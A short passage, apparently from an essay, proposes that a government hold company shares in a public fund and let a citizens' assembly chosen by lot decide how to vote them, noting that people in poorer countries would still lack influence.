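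A government could combine the two approaches by holding shares in a public fund and letting an assembly chosen by lot decide how to vote them. Rich and poor citizens would then have an equal chance of influencing the company. People in countries that could not afford such a fund would still have no chance to influence it.
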